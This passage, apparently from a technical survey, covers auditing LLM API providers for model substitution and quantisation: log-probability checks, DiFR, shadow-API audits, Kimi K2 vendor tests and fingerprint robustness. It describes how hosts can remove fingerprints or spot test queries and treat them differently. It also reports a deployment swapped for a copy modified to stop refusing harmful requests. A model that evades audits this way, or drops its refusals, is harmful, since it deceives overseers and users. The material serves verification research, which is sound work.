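Activation-DiFR needed about 10 bytes for the whole 32-token text on matching hardware, and more than 20 times as much data for the same model on different chips.

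### Sharing log-probabilities

Providers can also share the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens, which many programs can already return. *LOGIC* (Singh, 2025) describes a check for a network of independently owned graphics processors. Each machine returns the log-probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens at every step, which takes 25 to 31 bytes per token after compression. The company recomputes them at about ten random positions and compares the two sets with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between their distributions.

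In a test on Llama-3.2-3B, honest machines had p-values above 0.999, an FP8 copy had 0.150 and a smaller model had 0.006. Singh rejects anything below 0.95, a threshold that would fail honest machines 95% of the time in an ordinary test. It can work here because both sides compute probabilities for the same text, so honest values are nearly identical instead of being two independent samples. The p-value then acts as a similarity score, and 0.150 doesn't mean a 15% chance of a false alarm. The results cover one model on two types of graphics card and don't include a 4-bit copy.

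Some commercial services return log-probabilities without any special arrangement. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) found that 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them. The values fluctuate between identical requests. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured such fluctuations in token probabilities on four types of chip. The fluctuations can appear even when the chosen token stays the same.

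Averaging removes much of this noise. Chauvin and colleagues send the one-letter prompt "x" about ten times, request one token of output each time and average the log-probability of each token returned. They compare these averages with earlier ones from the same service. Across 290 slightly altered copies of five models, the method had an average AUC of 0.915, compared with 0.670 for Gao and colleagues' test of whole replies. Checking a service every hour would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

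The altered copies came from fine-tuning, pruning and random noise, so the experiment didn't test quantisation directly. It did detect the removal of about one weight in a thousand, a much smaller change than 4-bit rounding. But the method only shows that a service has changed since an earlier measurement, not why. It would detect no change if the provider had quantised its model from the first day.

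### Did the model write the text?

Hidden states and log-probabilities can show that a provider ran the correct model on a text, but not that the model wrote it. A provider could take text from any source, run the correct model over it and send valid values. *DiFR* calls this the difference between reconstructability and generation authenticity.

The researchers argue that a provider has little reason to cheat in this way, because it would still have to pay for running the full model. But running a model over finished text is often several times as fast as generating it, so a provider that wrote replies with a 4-bit copy and then processed them with the original could still save some money.

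Token-DiFR closes most of this gap because it checks the choice of each token. Text from another source would agree with the shared noise only where the next token was nearly certain. But Token-DiFR checks only the tokens, so a 4-bit copy passes wherever it chooses the same tokens as the original. The researchers recommend using both methods for critical applications.

### When an honest 4-bit model fails

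Token-DiFR measures the distance from a chosen reference, and even an honest 4-bit model differs somewhat from a full-precision one. *Detecting 4-Bit Adversaries at the Token Level*, a 2026 workshop paper, tested whether the method could tell honestly quantised models from ones that someone had altered to misbehave after quantisation. The test used three small models and two 4-bit formats from bitsandbytes, NF4 and FP4.

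With a full-precision reference, Token-DiFR also flagged the honest 4-bit models, so investigators could not infer intent from a mismatch. Adding a baseline from an honest model at the same precision as the one being served eliminated the false alarms, and the test still flagged every altered model. To make such a baseline, the investigator has to know which 4-bit format the provider uses.

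## What does a fingerprint match or mismatch prove?

Someone who asks whether a service "is really" model A may mean any of four claims: that the service's model descends from A, that it runs A at the stated precision, that it behaves as A did in an earlier test, or that a particular text came from A. For a 2-bit copy sold as the original, the first claim is true and the second is false. The table shows which evidence bears on each claim and what a match or mismatch leaves open.

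| Claim | Relevant evidence | Still open after a match | Still open after a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| It descends from A | Lineage fingerprint | Its precision, any fine-tuning, and which model came first | Whether rounding or rearranged weights hid the link |
| It runs A at the stated precision | Configuration fingerprint | Changes too small to detect, or in replies outside the sample | Whether precision, settings, software or another model is the cause |
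| It behaves as A did | The original tests, repeated | Any behaviour the tests left out | What caused the change |
| This text came from A | A record of that reply, such as its random seed | Whether a close copy would have chosen the same tokens | Whether a wrong seed, different software or later editing is the cause |

Proof that a model descends from the right original can't replace a new safety test, as an incident in November 2026 showed. For about 53 hours, an intruder replaced a deployment of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash at the company Prime Intellect with a public copy that someone had modified to stop it refusing requests. According to Prime Intellect's *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026*, the modified copy did as well as the original on GPQA Diamond and on τ-bench, a test of tool use. The original refused 98 of 100 harmful requests on one benchmark and 198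 of 240 on another, while the copy refused 1 and none. A lineage test should have reported a match, because the copy did descend from the right model. An investigator would have had to test refusals to find the problem.

The fourth claim is the hardest to support, because most tests assess a whole service rather than a single text. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) distinguishes substitution, where another model writes every reply, from dilution, where it writes only some of them. If a provider sends one request in ten to another model, a test may correctly flag the service even though A wrote 90% of the replies. A service can also pass when another model wrote some of its replies. In one of *API-TAIL*'s experiments, the previous release of the claimed Qwen model wrote a quarter of the long replies, and the test flagged the mixture in at most 7% of audits.

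Checking a single text requires a record of how the model produced it. Token-DiFR, which replays the random choices behind a reply, comes closest to such a check, but it can't reliably recognise a 4-bit copy from a short reply.

### How often is a flagged service misdescribed?

Bruckner's test of one-word answers had false positive and false negative rates of 7.3% each. Suppose an investigator applies a test with these error rates to 1,000 endpoints, where an endpoint is one provider's service for one model. If 10% of the endpoints run something other than what their providers advertise, the test flags about 93 of those 100 and about 66 of the other 900. About 59% of the flagged endpoints are therefore misdescribed, and the rest are false alarms. Fewer than 1% of the endpoints that pass are misdescribed.

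The calculation is shorter in odds:

odds after a flag = odds before × (true positive rate / false positive rate)

Before the test, the odds that an endpoint is misdescribed are 1 to 9. A misdescribed endpoint is 12.7 times as likely to be flagged as a correctly described one (0.927/0.073), so one flag raises the odds to about 1.4 to 1. If a second test has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first test's, a second flag multiplies the odds by 12.7 again, to about 18 to 1, a probability of 95%. Requiring two flags misses more of the misdescribed endpoints, since only 86 of the 100 would fail both tests.

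Two tests on the same service often share a source of error. For example, an honest provider's hidden system prompt could change the replies enough to fail both tests. If half of the first test's false alarms recur in the second, two flags give a probability of 72% instead of 95%. Repeating the same test with more prompts reduces random error but does not remove an error the tests share.

The 7.3% also comes from telling whole models apart, which is easier than detecting quantisation. Model Equality Testing, which compares two sets of replies, detected an 8-bit copy of Llama-3.1-8B in only 8% of trials, with a false positive rate of about 5%. If one endpoint in ten ran such a copy, a flag would raise the probability of quantisation from 10% to only 15%, and a pass would lower it to only 9.7%.

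### The audit of shadow services

Some companies resell access to closed models such as GPT-5 in places where the developers don't offer it, without documenting how they reach the model. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) call these services shadow APIs in *Real Money, Fake Models*. They found 17 of them in the code behind 187 research papers. Between September and December 2025 they audited three, checking eight models on each, or 24 endpoints in total. They picked the three partly for their popularity, so the results don't show how common fake models are among the other 14.

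The main test was LLMmap, which sends a model a fixed set of questions and finds the closest match in a database of known models. Eleven of the 24 endpoints matched a different model from the one advertised. Three more matched the advertised model, but at an unusually large distance.

To measure the error rates, the researchers set up six endpoints of their own, three honest and three with a known substitute. LLMmap wrongly flagged the honest ones 3% of the time and missed the substitutes 5% of the time. Model Equality Testing wrongly flagged the honest ones 4.7% of the time and missed the substitutes 18.7% of the time. At a false positive rate of 3%, fewer than one of 24 honest endpoints would fail on average, so test error is unlikely to explain 11 failures.

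The evidence for how many endpoints failed is stronger than the evidence for which models they were running instead. On two services, LLMmap matched the supposed GPT-5 to GLM-4-9B, an open model with 9 billion weights. Yet those endpoints scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems. A model as small as GLM-4-9B should do far worse. The matches were also poor, at distances of 20.9 and 23.5, compared with 13.1 between the official GPT-5 and its own database entry. LLMmap always returns a model from its database, and the model actually being served may not have been in it.

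By contrast, LLMmap recognised Gemini 2.5 Flash on all three services, but the model's accuracy there on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, was about 37%, against 83.8% on Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the services ran the real model with its reasoning reduced or switched off to save money. If so, the first claim would be true and the third false, with no change in precision.

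The result could also depend on the questions. Model Equality Testing found no difference between one service's model and the official GPT-5 on AIME problems, but did find one on GPQA questions. Zhang and colleagues say that tests of this kind can't establish whether a substitute is quantised, fine-tuned or another version. They use the term "deceptive model claim" only where the fingerprint matches a specific other model, and even then they draw no conclusion about the operator's intent.

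*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) audited 28 endpoints on six reselling platforms and flagged seven. The test uses questions about obscure numerical facts that a model answers consistently, even if wrongly. Each of four models repeated its own recorded answers 84% to 93% of the time, while other models gave those answers 44% to 79% of the time. An endpoint fails if it departs from the recorded answers significantly more often than the official service does. At the paper's 5% threshold, one would expect at most one or two false alarms among 28 honest endpoints. A result of "same" means only that the test didn't find enough disagreement to rule out the official service.

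### Why the same Kimi K2 weights gave different results

Moonshot AI publishes the weights of Kimi K2, so many companies can serve it. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* compares their services with the official one on 4,000 requests, some of which call for a tool. Its first measure is whether a vendor's model calls a tool on the same requests as the official service:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of the vendor's tool calls made on requests where the official service also called a tool. R is the share of the official service's tool calls that the vendor's model also made. The second measure is the share of calls in the correct format. The table gives some of the November 2025 results for Kimi K2 0905.

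| Service | Agreement on when to call a tool (F1) | Calls in the correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Official service, repeated runs | 84% on average | 100% |
| Fireworks | at least 80% | 100% |
| vLLM, run with the published weights | at least 80% | 76.0% |
| Together | at least 80% | 72.0% |
| Groq | 69.5% | 100% |
| Nebius | 50.6% | 84.5% |

Repeated runs of the official service agreed only 84% of the time, and the worst run scored 82.7%, so Moonshot AI set the pass mark at 80%. Groq and Nebius fell clearly below it. The results don't show why, and they don't include the precision at which each vendor ran the model.

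vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* explains what caused the failures on vLLM. An engineer's first attempt to run the published weights produced only 218 working tool calls, while the official service made more than 1,200. The program left out the marker for the start of the model's reply, inserted stray text wherever an earlier message was empty, and discarded calls whose labels were in a slightly unexpected format. After Moonshot AI corrected the prompt template, 1,007 of 1,325 calls worked and F1 reached 83.6%, about as high as the official service's agreement with itself.

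Many of the remaining failures were calls to tools that the request had not offered. The official service prevents these with a component that restricts which tokens the model can produce, which vLLM lacked. A vendor could therefore run the exact published weights and still fail to match the official service.

Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* traces many complaints about low scores on Kimi K2 Thinking to the wrong sampling settings. The company's newer tests check the settings first, and they include long mathematics problems because these expose cache faults and quantisation damage that short tests miss. A low score on those problems would not show which of the two was responsible.

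Even a developer's own service can fail a test that allows for too few settings. When *API-TAIL* removed repetition penalties from its list of legitimate settings, the test flagged the official Qwen service in 26.9% of audits, up from 3.5%. The full test also flagged a service that openly adds its own system prompt, in 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with long ones.

Precision is a particularly poor default explanation for a mismatch with Kimi K2 Thinking, because Moonshot AI released that model at four bits. In the same November tests, the model made 3,657 tool calls when served by the vendor Chutes and 1,958 on the official service. A vendor using the published 4-bit weights correctly should not differ that much.

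### Token Arena's fidelity score

Gao, Wang and Yu (2026), in *Token Arena*, express the distance between a service and its reference as a single score:

F = 100 × (1 − D/Z)

D is a symmetric version of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two services' token probabilities on 1,024 prompts, and Z is a scaling constant. An endpoint is labelled "faithful" at 99.5 or above, "drifted" between 95 and 99.5, and "quantized or modified" below 95.

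Of 19 endpoints that serve OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the 13 in the 16-bit group had an average score of 99.7, while the six labelled FP8 or sold as a faster version such as "Turbo" averaged 92.1. Those six also scored nine points lower on AIME 2025. The gap is large, but the providers had labelled these endpoints themselves, so the comparison doesn't show that the score can detect quantisation that a provider hides. A faster version may also differ in ways other than precision.

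The choice of reference also makes a mismatch harder to interpret. Gao, Wang and Yu compared every endpoint with a 16-bit one run by the company Cerebras, and they acknowledge that a third party's service is a weaker reference than the developer's own. OpenAI released most of this model's weights in MXFP4, a 4-bit format, so a 16-bit service can't contain more detail than the release. A low score shows that a service differs from Cerebras's, but not that it has rounded OpenAI's weights any further. *DiFR* found that Cerebras's Llama service used an unusual prompt format. If the reference here did too, every service using the standard format would lose points.

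### Dishonest providers

Most of the survival rates in earlier sections come from ordinary quantisation that wasn't intended to remove the fingerprint. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) examines whether fingerprints also survive when the model's host has its weights and is trying to avoid identification. The host knows how the fingerprinting scheme works but doesn't know the owner's secrets.

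For eight of the ten schemes tested, the owner could no longer verify any fingerprint queries, and for the other two, 94% and 65% of the queries failed. The models remained useful to ordinary customers. The ten schemes include Instructional Fingerprinting, Chain & Hash and ProFLingo, which kept between 70% and 100% of their fingerprint replies at four bits in *CTCC*'s tests. A missing fingerprint is therefore much weaker evidence of innocence if the host had a reason to remove it.

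A match can mislead as well. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* cites work by Zhang, Li and Wang in which a weaker model passed fingerprint tests as a different model. An owner can be more confident in a match if the secret questions have never been used and the provider has had no chance to learn the answers.

Configuration tests face a separate problem, which Hoque, Riya and colleagues (2026), in *The Fingerprinting Paradox*, analysed for image classifiers. These tests save queries by using inputs whose answers change easily when someone modifies the model. Let Δ be how much more often a modification changes the answers to test images than to ordinary images. Hoque and colleagues prove that a provider can tell the two kinds of image apart with an accuracy of at least

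(1 + Δ) / 2

where the accuracy is the average of the rates for test images and ordinary images. Across five schemes, Δ averaged between 0.06 and 0.42, which guarantees an accuracy of 53% to 71%. In practice, a provider who knew the scheme could recognise the test images almost perfectly. A provider who recognises a test can give it special treatment, so the result says nothing about what customers receive.

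Making the test images less conspicuous made them less sensitive or harder to produce. One version needed about as many queries as ordinary images would. The experiments did not include language models, but the theorem's reasoning doesn't depend on images. Prompts built from random tokens or near-ties probably also become less sensitive or harder to produce when made less conspicuous.

Test designers have responded mainly by making their tests look like normal use. Fang and colleagues, for example, use short factual questions. The investigator prepares a set once for each official model and can privately replace it later. Once a set was ready, an audit of GPT-6 Astra cost about 67 cents. Fang and colleagues accept that their method offers no guarantee against a provider who recognises every question. *Token Arena* changes its prompts daily, includes some that are in no public test, and sends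 requests from several regions without identifying itself.

Nasery and colleagues want designers to test fingerprints against deliberate removal from the start. They also note that an owner can accept approximate replies instead of exact ones, which makes a fingerprint harder to remove but raises the risk of a false match. With Token-DiFR, an investigator can choose ordinary customer replies after the provider has sent them, so the provider has no special query to recognise. The provider still has to share its seeds and sampling method.

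### A two-stage check for a suspected 2-bit copy

If the owner of model A thinks that a service is running a 2-bit copy of it, she should first test lineage, meaning whether the service's model descends from hers. Almost any unrelated model would also fail a configuration test against A, so a mismatch suggests quantisation only once she has good evidence of descent.

If she can get the files, she can compare the weights after reversing any reordering or rotation. If she has only the model's replies, a planted fingerprint gives the clearest result, although nobody has tested one at two bits. With the ten Chain & Hash questions described earlier, an unmarked model would pass about once in 22,000 attempts. A copy would pass 62% of the time if it still gave each planted answer 20% of the time.

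Starting from even odds, a match would then raise the probability of descent above 99.9%. A failure would lower it only to about 28%, because a real copy would fail 38% of the time. The owner should therefore run the same test on 2-bit copies she makes herself with several quantisation methods. If most of those fail, the service's failure is very weak evidence against descent. She should also test 2-bit copies of unrelated models, in case collapsed models match falsely.

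The second stage is to check the configuration. If she has the files, she can count the distinct values among the weights that share a scale. At two bits there can be at most four, even in a 16-bit file. This check fails if the quantisation method rounds groups of weights together or if someone has reversed a rotation after rounding.

With only the replies, she has to build a set of models for comparison:

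1. She runs A as published, along with copies at eight, four, three and two bits made by different methods. She includes a fine-tuned version, because fine-tuning can also produce a lineage match and a configuration mismatch.
2. She gives them all the service's temperature, system prompt and prompt format, as far as she can find them out.
3. She runs each model several times on different hardware and software to measure the noise floor.
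4. She compares the service's replies with each model's, using a fresh set of ordinary prompts.
5. She repeats the comparison on other days. Providers can change models without notice, and Zhang and colleagues recommend repeating some checks daily or every few thousand requests.

If the published version matches the service once both use the same settings, the difference in settings was enough to explain the earlier mismatch. The table lists the main outcomes.

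| Lineage | Configuration | What the owner can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Match | Fits a 2-bit copy and none of the others | The service probably runs a 2-bit descendant of A |
| Match | Fits A as published | There is no sign of 2-bit rounding, but an 8-bit copy could have passed |
| Match | Fits none of the models | The service runs a descendant of A with some unknown change |
| No match | Fits none of the models | It may be another model or a badly damaged copy of A |

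In the last case, more prompts may not help, and the owner's best chance is to obtain the files and compare the weights.
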